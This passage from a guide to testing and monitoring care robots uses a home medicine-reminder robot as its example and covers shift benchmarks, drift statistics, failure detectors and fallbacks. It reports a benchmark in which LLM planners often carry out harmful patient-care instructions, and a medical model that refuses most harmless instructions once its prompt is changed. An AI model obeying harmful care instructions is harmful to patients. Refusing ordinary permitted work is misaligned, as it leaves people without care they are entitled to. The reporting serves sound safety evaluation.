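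More trials of the same kind cannot distinguish these two detectors. The tester needs to deliberately change the conditions to ones where the detectors would produce different results.

### Changing the conditions on purpose

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 42 such changes for robot arms at a simulated table. Of these, 22 are static shifts, which are present before the robot starts, such as a basket in an unfamiliar place. The other 20 are runtime shifts, which happen while the robot is working, such as a basket that moves as the arm reaches for it. It reports results for 17 robot models on eight tasks kept separate from those offered for training.

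Under unchanged conditions, the models succeeded on 64% to 98.5% of attempts. Their average success rates fell to between 34% and 71% under static shifts and between 35% and 82% under runtime shifts. The models that did better under unchanged conditions did not always do better under shifts. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 under unchanged conditions (97.8% versus 93.3%) but less often under runtime shifts (70.1% versus 73.8%).

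A static test, where conditions change before the task starts, is a poor substitute for a runtime test, where they change during the task. The model LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the place where it had to put an object changed before the task, but only 29% when it changed during the task. When the camera changed instead, the model succeeded 6% of the time in the static test and 61% in the runtime test. The runtime rate may have been higher because the arm had already done much of the task before the camera changed.

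The most worrying results come from combined changes. The benchmark paired two static shifts that five models had handled fairly well separately. π0.5 had succeeded on 70% of attempts with one shift and 92.5% with the other. If the two had acted independently, it should have succeeded on about 65% with both, but it succeeded on 12.5%. The other four models did about as badly. Since 12.5% is one in eight and there were eight tasks, the models may have failed at almost everything except one task. The combination may also have made most of the tasks too hard for any current model.

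The medicine robot needs different shifts, but these can also be introduced either before or during a run. On some evenings, the tester can leave a chair in the hall, slide the mat towards the edge of the bed or disconnect the router before eight o'clock. On others, similar changes can happen after the robot has set off. Someone can roll the walking frame into its path, the woman can get up just as it arrives, or the connection can drop while she is answering.

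The eight data sources in the inventory form 28 pairs, and testing each pair 299 times would take 8,372 trials. It makes more sense to start with pairs that a single cause can disrupt at once. For example, a broadband failure cuts off both the care record and the language model, and late evening brings both dim light and tired, indistinct speech.

The tests should also include changes that make the usual action wrong. LIBERO-Pro2.0 removed the object that a model was supposed to pick up, and the arm still made its usual grasping movement. The equivalent test for the medicine robot is an empty dispenser. The robot fails if it drives to the bedroom and announces a dose it isn't carrying, even if it drives smoothly.

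More training may fix a robot that fails a shift test, depending on the shift. After π0.5 trained on ten demonstrations of each of eight other tasks under changed conditions, its success rate on the benchmark rose from 20% to 96% with obstacles in its path, but only from 8% to 21% with changed cameras. A manufacturer who trains on an operator's test conditions should expect the operator to choose new ones for the next test.

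The response to a disturbance needs testing too. Pausing after a runtime shift raised success rates by 19 to 28 percentage points for four models but lowered the rate by 16 points for a fifth model, so operators can't assume that a brief pause is always harmless.

### Instructions the robot should refuse

Tests under changed conditions check whether a robot can still do what someone asks, but a care robot also has to recognise requests it should not carry out. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models, each as the planner for a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model could choose from 11 robot skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Each received 270 harmful instructions, one at a time, with 30 in each of nine categories. The instructions included ignoring an emergency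 alarm, giving one patient another patient's medicine and pushing someone out of bed.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. On average, the models violated them in 54.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights, which a care provider might prefer because they keep patient data on site. Extra training on medical material did not significantly improve the results overall.

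Most model families did worse on instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a device than on instructions to steal supplies or damage the building. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the harm is obvious from the wording of an instruction to steal, whereas a request to change an oxygen setting sounds like ordinary care. The medicine robot's riskiest requests also sound plausible. "Bring me another one, I dropped it" could be true, or the person asking could have forgotten that she took the tablet.

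A robot can avoid every violation by refusing everything, so the researchers also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one. The models wrongly refused 11.9% of these on average. The smallest version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, shows why both tests are necessary. It refused 7% of harmless instructions at first, but 96.3% once its prompt included a reminder to behave responsibly. A supplier could make that kind of change in a minute, and it would have made the robot useless.

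The percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting harm in a home. The researchers used no physical robot, turned off extended reasoning for most models, and checked only 45 of the judge's verdicts by hand. Newer models violated the principles less often, so models released since April 2026 may do better.

The size of the test also limits what a perfect score would show. If a model refused all 270 instructions, that would be evidence only that its violation rate on similar instructions is below about 1.1%. Refusing all 30 instructions in one category would be evidence only that the rate for that category is below about 10%. An operator who cares mainly about medicines therefore needs many more medicine instructions than a general benchmark contains.

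### Older users and test cases from care staff

The people in a test should resemble those who will use the robot. In *Navigating the future of artificial intelligence technologies*, a review of AI in the care of older adults, Abadir, Dineen and colleagues (2025) find that diverse older adults are under-represented in training data and that few tools for predicting health risks have been validated in older, diverse populations. Falls are especially hard to test because researchers cannot ask frail people to fall on purpose. They often use healthy volunteers instead, but a 25-year-old acting out a fall moves differently from an 84-year-old woman who falls while holding a walking frame.

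A total can hide this gap. If 299 voice trials are faultless, 270 with the manufacturer's staff and 29 with people over 80, the test supports 99% reliability for that mix of speakers but only 90% for people over 80. The required number of trials should therefore be met within the group that will use the robot, and preferably among those whose speech is hardest to understand.

Care staff know about situations that engineers are likely to miss. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, interviewed 31 nursing assistants at five facilities in Chengdu, China. One described a resident who says "sit down" when he wants to stand up, and asked whether a robot would understand. Even if a robot transcribed his words correctly, it could still move into his path as he rises.

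Testers could use several more cases from the interviews. Some residents secretly lower their bed rails at night, and some press the call bell repeatedly. Others cry out at a light touch, sometimes in pain and sometimes because they want company. The assistant who raised the "sit down" case also worried that a robot helping someone into trousers would not notice that the person's leg could not bend.

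Most of the 31 assistants had never used a care robot, so their accounts are weak evidence of how robots fail. This matters less for test cases, which only need to describe residents accurately, because the assistants look after residents every day. Staff and engineers should agree on the right response to each case before the test. For example, if a person says "sit down" while getting up, the right response might be for the robot to stop, keep clear and call a carer. Someone can act out the scene with different voices, speeds and starting positions until there are enough trials to assess the robot's response.

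### ISO 13482 and assurance cases

A manufacturer may offer a certificate in place of such tests, usually for ISO 13482, the international safety standard for care robots. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from listed hazards through safe design, protective measures and instructions for use. ISO acknowledges that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions existed when it published the standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, there was also little real-world experience with service robots to draw on.

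A revision of ISO 13482 is at or near publication. ISO lists it as a final draft in the approval phase, while *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, refers to a 2026 edition. A buyer should ask which edition a certificate cites, because the editions differ considerably. The 2024 draft drops robots that carry people and adds cyber-security and data protection. It has separate clauses on autonomous decisions and on navigation, each with a part on verification and validation.

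Both editions leave gaps that matter for the medicine robot. The draft excludes robots that are medical devices, and a robot that handles prescription drugs may be one. Its requirements apply to the manufacturer and the supplier, so a certificate does not show that anyone has checked the robot in a particular home. A footnote tells users to consider whether some of the body measurements and approach speeds the draft takes from other standards suit elderly people. *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care*, a journal's call for research, identifies two further gaps in existing standards, which need better evidence on how changes in the surroundings and a user's worsening condition affect safety.

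An assurance case can cover some of this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The University of York has published two methods for building one. AMLAS, from 2021, is for machine learning components. It requires developers to derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system, justify their choice of data, and verify the model on data they did not use to develop it. SACE, from 2022, is for the whole autonomous system, including what it should do outside its intended conditions.

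Neither method prescribes a pass rate or a number of trials, and AMLAS concentrates on models that finish learning before release. The operator still has to supply the figures, but an assurance case records what each one depends on. For the medicine robot, one claim might be that the reminder reaches her at least 99% of the time. The evidence would be 299 faultless trials, and the stated assumptions would include the mat's software version and the thickness of the mattress. When the mattress is replaced, anyone who reads the case can see which claim the evidence no longer supports.

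### Simulated trials and hours in homes

Simulation is the easiest way to run large numbers of trials. In their study of the York planner, Hamilton and colleagues ran 25,000 simulated missions at each level of unpredictability, far more than any household could provide. With a single robot and one reminder each evening, 299 trials take ten months and 2,995 take more than eight years. Simulation also lets a tester repeat an evening exactly with one input changed, which is impossible with a real person.

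But a simulator contains only the faults that someone thought to include. Staniaszek and colleagues found a bug in their robot's localisation software that appeared only after long runs, when heat slowed the processor. They doubt they would have found it without a long deployment. At a second site, a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, all the robot's software occasionally shut down when an operator reconnected to it. They noticed this because construction work there forced them to change the schedule often, and they suspect the shutdown bug had also caused three unexplained failures at the first site.

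Each function can therefore have its own mix of tests. Route choice depends mostly on the map and the planner, so most of its trials can use simulation and replayed recordings. Tests of the mat, cameras and microphone need real hardware and real people, though each trial doesn't necessarily need a whole evening. Testing docking, overheating and lost connections requires weeks of ordinary running with everything switched on.

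A few real trials can show whether to trust the simulator. If it predicts a 98% success rate and the real robot fails five times in 30 attempts, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, because at a true rate of 98%, five or more failures would occur less than once in 1,000 such tests. Thirty successes in 30 attempts would be much weaker evidence that the simulator is right, since a robot with a true rate of 90% would achieve them about 4% of the time.

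Testing a robot in the home need not put the person at risk. The nursing assistants whom An and colleagues interviewed suggested starting with simple tasks that involve no direct contact with residents. The medicine robot could spend its first months giving reminders while a carer telephones at a quarter past eight each evening to check that the woman has taken her tablet. Those evenings count as trials as long as the carer does not help the robot.

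Falls are too rare for this approach. If the woman falls once in 50 evenings, collecting 299 real falls would take 41 years. The evidence has to come from acted falls, recordings of real ones and data pooled from many homes, and it will remain weaker than the evidence for reminders. An operator can depend less on the robot, for instance by having her keep a pendant alarm. If each device misses 5% of falls and their failures are independent, both miss the same fall one time in 400. Showing that a device is 95% reliable takes only 59 faultless trials. However, the failures are not independent if both devices call for help through the same router.

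## Monitoring inputs, plans and outcomes after release

Tests before release show how a robot performs with the mat, map and language model it had at the time. Any of these can change later, so someone has to check whether the robot still performs well. This is difficult because correct answers are rarely recorded. Nobody writes down each evening whether the woman was in bed at eight, so the operator can't simply count how often the robot was wrong.

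### Four things to watch

The operator can watch the robot's inputs, the outputs of its models, its plans and what happens to the person.

Inputs are the easiest to monitor because they arrive constantly and don't need to be compared with a correct answer. If the mattress mat reported "occupied" at eight nearly every evening in March but "empty" every evening in April, something has changed. But input checks can't detect a change in what the inputs mean, such as when a doctor moves a dose from eight o'clock to ten. They also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as a new lamp that brightens the camera images.

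Model outputs are the labels and commands that the robot's software produces, such as "fall" or "come back later". A rise in logged refusals may be the first sign that a vendor has updated the language model. Rare events are harder to monitor this way. A fall detector that has stopped working reports "no fall" every evening, but a working one does the same on almost every evening, so telling them apart requires a test, such as an acted fall.

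A robot's plan can change even when its inputs and outputs barely do, because two routes may be almost equally good. An engineer can measure how much each plan differs from the usual one and check that it still includes the reminder. These checks do not detect cases where the robot should have changed its usual plan but didn't.

Outcomes include doses left in the dispenser, falls the robot failed to report, and complaints. They matter most to the woman, but they often reveal a problem late. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but still does its job until it suddenly falls out. Similarly, a mat might wear for a year without causing a missed dose, then cause one every evening once its reading drops below the threshold.

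The operator can also deliberately collect a few correct answers, for example by having a carer telephone on one random evening a week to ask whether the reminder came. This gives 52 answers a year. Even if all 52 are "yes", the operator can be 95% confident only that the robot misses fewer than about 6% of reminders. That is too few calls to demonstrate 99% reliability, but the operator would quickly find out if the reminders stopped.

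Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish three timescales for monitoring, which are single decisions in real time, whole episodes such as one delivery, and the months over which engineers collect data and retrain models. A check for a slipped mat has to run the same evening, before the reminder is due. Most of the statistics below need many evenings of data, so they are better for detecting slow changes such as wear.

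### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) condenses a change in data into one number. Lenders use it to check whether new applicants resemble the people whose data went into a credit-scoring model. The operator sorts the data into categories and calculates:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

Here p is a category's share of the data in a reference period and q is its share now. A category adds nothing if its share stays the same and a positive amount if its share rises or falls.

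Suppose that in the first months the home's occupancy sensors place the woman in the bedroom in 50% of evening readings, in the living room in 30%, and in the kitchen or hall in 20%. Later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%:

PSI = (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

The robot may already have changed its route while the index is below 0.1, a level that by custom needs no action. In the earlier route example, it leaves the hall route once the success probability of the middle edge falls below 0.9648. Suppose the planner estimates that probability as 1 minus 0.15 times the kitchen-and-hall share. The estimate starts at 0.97 and falls to 0.955, so the robot now comes through the living room. It would have switched as soon as the share passed 23.5%, when the index was 0.008. The index measures how far the data have moved, but not how close the planner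 was to switching routes, so the operator has to watch the plans too.

The 0.1 level can also cause false alarms when there is little data. If nothing has changed, an index based on n independent readings in k categories averages about (k − 1)/n, assuming a large reference sample. With three categories and one reading on each of 30 evenings, the average is 0.067, and the index exceeds 0.1 by chance about 22% of the time. With 90 evenings, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1%. Taking ten readings an evening helps less than having ten times as many independent readings, because a woman who is in the living room at 7:10 is probably still there at 7:15.

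A category that was empty in the reference period makes the formula divide by zero. Software often avoids this by adding a small constant to each share, but a mat that reports "error" for the first time should trigger a separate alarm.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart compares each new reading with limits based on a period of normal operation, usually three standard deviations above and below the mean. Suppose the mat reads 58 kilograms on average when the woman is in bed, with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, so the limits are 52 and 64. If the readings follow a bell curve and nothing changes, the reading will fall outside the limits by chance on about one evening in 370.

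A reading of 40 kilograms would raise an alarm at once. But if wear lowers every reading by 2 kilograms, an alarm takes 44 evenings on average, because the chart treats each evening separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such changes sooner by adding up small shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (58 − xₜ) − 1)

Here xₜ is the reading on evening t. The 1 is an allowance in kilograms, usually half the change that the operator wants to detect, and it keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. Taking the maximum with 0 stops a run of high readings from hiding a later fall. If the alarm level is 10 and the mat reads exactly 56 every evening, the sum grows by 1 each time and raises the alarm on the tenth evening. With normal variation around 56, the alarm also takes about ten evenings on average. If nothing has changed, false alarms come about 930 evenings, or two and a half years,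 apart on average.

Counts, such as the number of times the robot stops each evening, need different limits. Standard limits for counts assume that events occur independently at a steady rate. A Laney u-chart widens or narrows these limits to match how much the counts really vary. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used this chart to find unusually busy and quiet weeks in a Boston hospital's nursing requests.

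A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) contrasts two ways to limit false alarms. Controlling the average time between them is reasonable when an occasional one is tolerable. When false alarms have very serious consequences, it makes more sense to control the probability of ever having one, which a martingale test can do.

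### How a martingale test works

A martingale test is a series of bets that something has changed. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by the result of each bet. If nothing had changed, each bet would break even on average. A large stake means the bets have won more often than luck can easily explain.

In the version that Luo and colleagues developed, the software bets on a guessing game. Engineers set aside some old recordings before release. After each new episode, the software pairs the new recording with a randomly chosen old one, and a small neural network guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network can only be right half the time, however well engineers have trained it. A correct guess multiplies the stake by 2e/(1 + e), or 1.462, and a wrong one by 2/(1 + e), or 0.538. These two numbers average exactly 1, so the bet is fair. After n episodes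 and S correct guesses, the stake is:

Mₙ = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

The operator chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, and the software raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α. For α = 5%, the alarm level is 20.

To see why this limits false alarms over the whole run, imagine a large number of robots for which nothing has changed. The software for each robot stops betting once its stake reaches 1/α. Because every bet is fair, the average stake across all the robots remains 1. Let P be the share of robots that have reached 1/α. Their stakes are at least 1/α and the others are at least 0, so the average stake is at least P × 1/α. This can't exceed 1, which gives:

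P ≤ α

The same argument holds for any number of evenings. This result is called Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. An ordinary test at the 5% level doesn't give this protection when repeated daily, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

The size of the bets determines which changes the test can detect. With the multipliers above, the stake tends to grow only if the network guesses correctly more than 62% of the time. If a subtle change lets it guess correctly 60% of the time, a test with an alarm level of 20 has about a 40% chance of never detecting the change.

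### From the 2022 experiments to newer tests

Luo and colleagues tried their method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. They built the reference set from morning and afternoon images, then fed in evening images in order as the light faded. With the alarm level at 100, which limits false alarms to 1%, their method raised an alarm after 14.45 taxi runs on average and missed none of 100 changes. An older martingale method took 161.18 runs on average and missed 34. Their method raised two false alarms in 300 trials without a change.

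They also used a real robot that floated across a granite table towards a docking target. After each run, they stuck another white strip over the target. The test raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed to dock at run 30. Neither of two older methods raised an alarm before the failure.

These results apply to a care robot only when changes are slow. The method counts each episode as one piece of evidence, because images from the same episode resemble each other. With one delivery each evening, 14 episodes take two weeks. That may be soon enough to catch a scratched scanner window, but if the mat slips, the woman could miss 14 reminders in that time.

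Hindy, who worked on that study, led a follow-up that looked for the cause of a change, *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran one test on the simulated aircraft's camera images and another on its position estimates. Camera noise set off the image test first, while a new airport set off the position test first. Both tests eventually responded to both problems, so identifying the cause depended on which alarm came first.

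Choosing the right repair made a large difference. Camera noise raised the mean squared error of the position estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera brought it back to 0.175, but retraining the model on recent images left it at 0.428. At a new airport, retraining reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, whereas a new camera left it at 0.759. Hindy and colleagues compared monitoring with maintenance on a fixed schedule. The scheduled aircraft crashed about four to six times in 1,000 runs, while the monitored one never did. However, when maintenance was twice as frequent as the changes, the scheduled aircraft had a lower average error than the monitored one.

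Newer methods address several weaknesses of these tests. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that adapts to mild changes instead of raising an alarm. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts sepsis from a patient's age. A slightly younger group of patients causes no alarm, but a much older group does, and so does a new infection that is especially severe in children. The test can also distinguish between the last two cases. However, it requires data on whether each patient developed sepsis, and households rarely have that kind of outcome data.

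Long quiet periods also make the 2022 test slower to detect a change. While nothing changes, a typical stake shrinks by about 11% per episode, although the average across many robots stays at 1. A new test needs 13 correct guesses in a row for its stake to reach 100, but a test that has run through 100 quiet evenings typically needs 44. The aircraft and docking experiments did not show this delay because the changes began as soon as monitoring did. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) finds that the delay grows in proportion to the quiet period for any constant bet, and proposes bets that adjust.

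Another remedy is to keep starting new tests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs 50 tests at once and raises the alarm threshold fiftyfold to compensate, from 20 to 1,000 for a 5% false-alarm target. It measures false-alarm rates in trials rather than proving a limit, because all the tests reuse one reference sample. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, prove a limit on false alarms for a fixed reference sample. They also prove that the sample's size limits how well any test of this general type can detect a change. A month of reference evenings may therefore be too little data to detect a small change, whichever of these tests the software uses.

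The most serious weakness of martingale monitors is the assumption that the order of the data carries no information as long as nothing has changed. Household data break this assumption constantly, because evenings get darker in autumn and a daughter may visit every Sunday. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran a martingale monitor on real data that included weather, traffic and electricity use. At the 5% level, the monitor should have raised an alarm in at most about 7 of 135 runs, but it raised one in all 135. On artificial data in random order, it raised an alarm in at most 1 run in 60.

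Some of the real data may have contained drift, but the whole system also raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs on artificial data without any drift, where the monitor tracked the errors of a model that kept adapting. During one event in the weather data, the automatic response to the alarms raised the forecast error to 12 times what it was without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend counting a monitor's alarms on clean data before relying on it. An operator can do this by replaying data from several months of evenings when the robot is known to have worked.

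### Twelve streams and a false alarm every other day

A test that seems strict for one data stream can produce far too many alarms for a whole robot. Suppose the operator tests twelve streams every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the streams are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

This comes to about 168 days a year. Anyone who gets a false alarm every other day will probably start ignoring them.

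Dividing the 5% by twelve gives each stream a limit of 0.42% and reduces the days with a false alarm to about 18 a year. With martingale tests, the operator can instead raise each alarm level from 20 to 240, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole run at or below 5% if the tests' assumptions hold. Detection is slower as a result, since the 2022 test would need 15 correct guesses in a row to reach 240, compared with 8 to reach 20.

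The 46% figure assumes that the streams are independent. If several share a router, they tend to raise alarms together, so there are fewer days with false alarms but more messages on each of those days. Dividing by twelve is valid whether or not the streams are independent.

The operator could also wait until the same stream fails its test on two consecutive evenings. If false alarms on different evenings are independent, this reduces them to about 3% of days. The extra day hardly matters for a worn scanner window, but for the mat it could mean another missed dose. The operator should therefore act on the mat's first alarm and accept more false ones.

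### Failure detectors for learned robot models

A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model can fail within seconds, often without producing a plan to inspect. Researchers have developed failure detectors for these robots. The detectors calculate a score as the robot works and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The tests below used robot arms, many of them simulated, and none involved care.

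A common way to set the threshold uses only successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest score from any of 19 such runs. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the others to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20, or 5%. The 5% figure is an average over possible sets of 19 runs, and for about one set in seven, the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

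Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared several detectors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. Their own detector, P², estimates from the robot model's internal values how much of the task remains and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind. SAFE, which comes in two versions, learns from examples of both success and failure. Robometer is a separate vision-language model that judges progress from images. With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, they caught these shares of the failures:

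| Detector | By a quarter of the run | By half | By three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P² | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Halfway through a run, even the best detector had caught little more than a third of the failures. An alarm near the end may come too late for a failure such as a dropped cup. But speed alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can be very fast and still useless if it immediately raises an alarm on every run.

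Performance also varied between tasks on a real robot arm. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a failed moment above a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. P² scored 0.92 on moving an open bag of sweets but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans are too small a part of the image to change the model's internal values much.

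New conditions weaken a failure detector as well as the robot it monitors. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the false-alarm guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the failure detector SAFE on a real arm with clutter, different lighting and new objects. They measured F1, which rewards catching failures and penalises false alarms. With one robot model, SAFE scored 0.41, while predicting failure every time scored 0.73. Adding cluttered scenes and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. With another robot model, the same additions raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

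Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set the alarm threshold to meet two targets, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time. If the data can't support both, their method reports this instead of choosing a threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, both targets were met on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for two older methods.

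These guarantees are better, but the false-alarm targets ranged from 10% to 50%, which would be far too high for a robot that works every day. On a real arm with an unfamiliar task, the detector caught only 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct. If π is the share of runs that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

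P(failure | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

P² detects 64% of failed runs (D) and raises false alarms on 5% of successful ones (F). If one run in ten fails, 59% of its alarms are correct. If the manufacturer improves the robot so that only one run in 100 fails, the same detector's alarms are correct only 11% of the time. An operator therefore needs to know the robot's failure rate, as well as D and F, to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct.

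### Monitoring forecasts on hospital floors

A monitor can also adjust the robots' plans without sending anyone an alarm. In an August 2026 study, Garces and colleagues simulated six robots that measured vital signs and three that delivered medicines. The robots handled about 93,000 real nursing requests from four floors of the hospital, including its busiest and quietest weeks. The planner forecast the next hour's requests so that it could, for example, keep a delivery robot free for an urgent dose, but it sent robots only to requests that had actually been made.

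Every five minutes, the software compared its forecasts with the requests that had arrived. When predicted requests did not arrive, it gave similar forecasts less weight, down to a minimum of 5%. Whenever something more urgent came in, it also reconsidered tasks that robots had not yet started.

The planner and most of the simpler planners in the comparison completed every request, but the planner had shorter waits. In the busiest weeks, its median daily average wait was about 5% lower than with the other methods. The median for the longest waits, measured at the 95th percentile, was about 10% lower.

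Most of the benefit from adapting came from reconsidering unstarted tasks. In busy weeks, the average wait was 49.25 seconds without reweighting forecasts or reconsidering tasks, 49.39 with only reweighting, 46.78 with only reconsidering, and 46.01 with both. Detecting that a forecast was wrong therefore helped little unless the planner could also undo decisions based on it.

Garces and colleagues did not use a physical robot or measure how nurses or patients would react to the changed assignments. They leave the downsides of such disruption to future work. For a person with dementia, saving three seconds would not justify a last-minute change of robot.

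Evidence from clinical AI supports monitoring both data and people's reports. Software detected harmful shifts in data at seven hospitals without needing confirmed diagnoses, but in Michigan, nurses' complaints revealed a problem with sepsis alerts. A monitoring plan for a home therefore needs both statistics and a telephone number for complaints.

### A monitoring schedule for the medicine robot

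The schedule below uses invented thresholds and response times. An operator would set them with the manufacturer, the family and the care team.

| Measure | Threshold | Person responsible | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mat and bedroom camera, compared at 7:45 each evening | They disagree, or either sends no reading | Daughter | Before 8:15 |
| Dispenser, checked at 8:30 each evening | The dose is still there | Daughter | 30 minutes |
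| Reminder in each evening's plan | Missing once while a dose is due | Support line | Before 8:15 |
| Route taken each evening | Living-room route twice in a week with the hall clear | Support line | Two working days |
| Mat's weight reading, as a cumulative sum | 10 kilograms | Visiting carer | Next visit |
| Room shares over the last 90 evenings | Stability index of 0.1 | Care team | One week |
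| Twenty fixed phrases, sent to the language model weekly | The same phrase gives a wrong command three times running | Robot manufacturer | One working day |
| Test of the fall alarm, monthly | The call does not reach the daughter | Alarm company | Same day |
| Robot's log | No entries for 24 hours | Support line | Next morning |
| Complaints from the woman or her visitors | Any report of odd behaviour | Support line | One working day |

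Response times depend on the possible harm. A missing dose needs a phone call that evening, while a change in the room shares can wait until someone has asked the woman whether her routine has changed. The robot uses its fallback until a person responds.

The phrase test reruns any phrase that gets a wrong answer, because a language model can reply differently to the same phrase. At the 7% rate measured for one model, twenty phrases would produce one or two different commands a week even without an update. If the variations are independent, one of the twenty phrases would go wrong three times in a row only about once in three years. The robot manufacturer should still review any reply that could lead to a second dose, even if it occurs only once.

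The log needs its own check because a monitor that has crashed raises no alarms. Hobbit's logging failed silently. Every person in the table also needs a deputy, since the daughter will sometimes be on a plane or asleep. To test the schedule before relying on it, the installer can unplug the mat one evening without warning the support line and see whether anyone rings the woman before 8:15.

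## Limiting the harm when a plan cannot be trusted

A monitor can detect at 7:45 that data from the mat and the bedroom camera conflict, but the daughter may not respond until 8:15. In the meantime, the robot has to do something about the reminder. Before the robot starts work, the operator and the manufacturer should decide what it will do, because stopping, the obvious choice, can itself do harm.

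### Choosing a fallback for each function

Stopping suits a robot that carries bed linen, but a robot lifting someone out of bed might drop them if it cuts power to its motors, or leave them hanging in a sling if it holds still. It needs brakes that hold without power and a way to lower the person slowly. Even the medicine robot could cause a fall if it stopped in a dark doorway on the woman's way to the toilet.

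Some robots can do less instead of stopping. *Semantic–Physical Sensor Fusion for Safe Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Dual-Arm Rehabilitation* describes a robot that guides patients through repetitive exercises. When a patient needs lower intensity, the robot halves the size of each movement and takes 1.6 times as long to complete it, which cuts its speed to about 31% of normal. In an emergency, it freezes in place so it doesn't drag the patient back to the centre position. A language model chooses between these responses, so a robot like this also needs an emergency stop that works without the model.

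A robot can also stop by withholding a reminder, which people are less likely to notice. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, which covers clinical software, not robots, uses "recovery margin" for the remaining opportunity to correct a mistake. The margin depends on the patient's condition, whether someone can step in soon enough, and whether enough reliable information remains to recognise the problem. A silently skipped reminder worsens all three, because the dose gets later, the daughter goes to bed, and the log wrongly records that nobody was at home.

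Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose limiting what a clinical robot may do according to how well people can recover from its failures. Their criteria are whether people can detect and interrupt a failure, whether they can reverse it or compensate for it medically, and whether its consequences are limited. If an action fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse to authorise it, however competent the robot is. The framework still needs testing in practice.

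By these criteria, the medicine robot can probably give reminders, because if one fails, the daughter can find the leftover dose and telephone. But if the robot chooses which tablet to bring, no fallback can undo a wrong choice once the woman has swallowed the tablet. It is safer for the pharmacy to fill sealed compartments, one per dose, so that the robot never chooses the drug.

For the other decisions, invented fallbacks might look like this:

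| Function | Reason for doubt | Harm if the robot just stops | Fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Scanner readings don't match the map | It blocks a dark doorway | Stop, turn on a light, speak and call the support line | Speaker, mobile connection |
| Choosing a route | Two routes score almost the same | The dose arrives late | Take the usual route if it is clear | Laser scanner |
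| Giving the reminder | Mat and camera disagree | A missed dose | Ask aloud at the bedroom door, then ring the daughter if nobody answers | Microphone, speaker, mobile connection |
| Bringing the dose | Care record and dispenser label disagree | A late dose | Leave the dose where it is and ring the daughter, then the pharmacist | Mobile connection |
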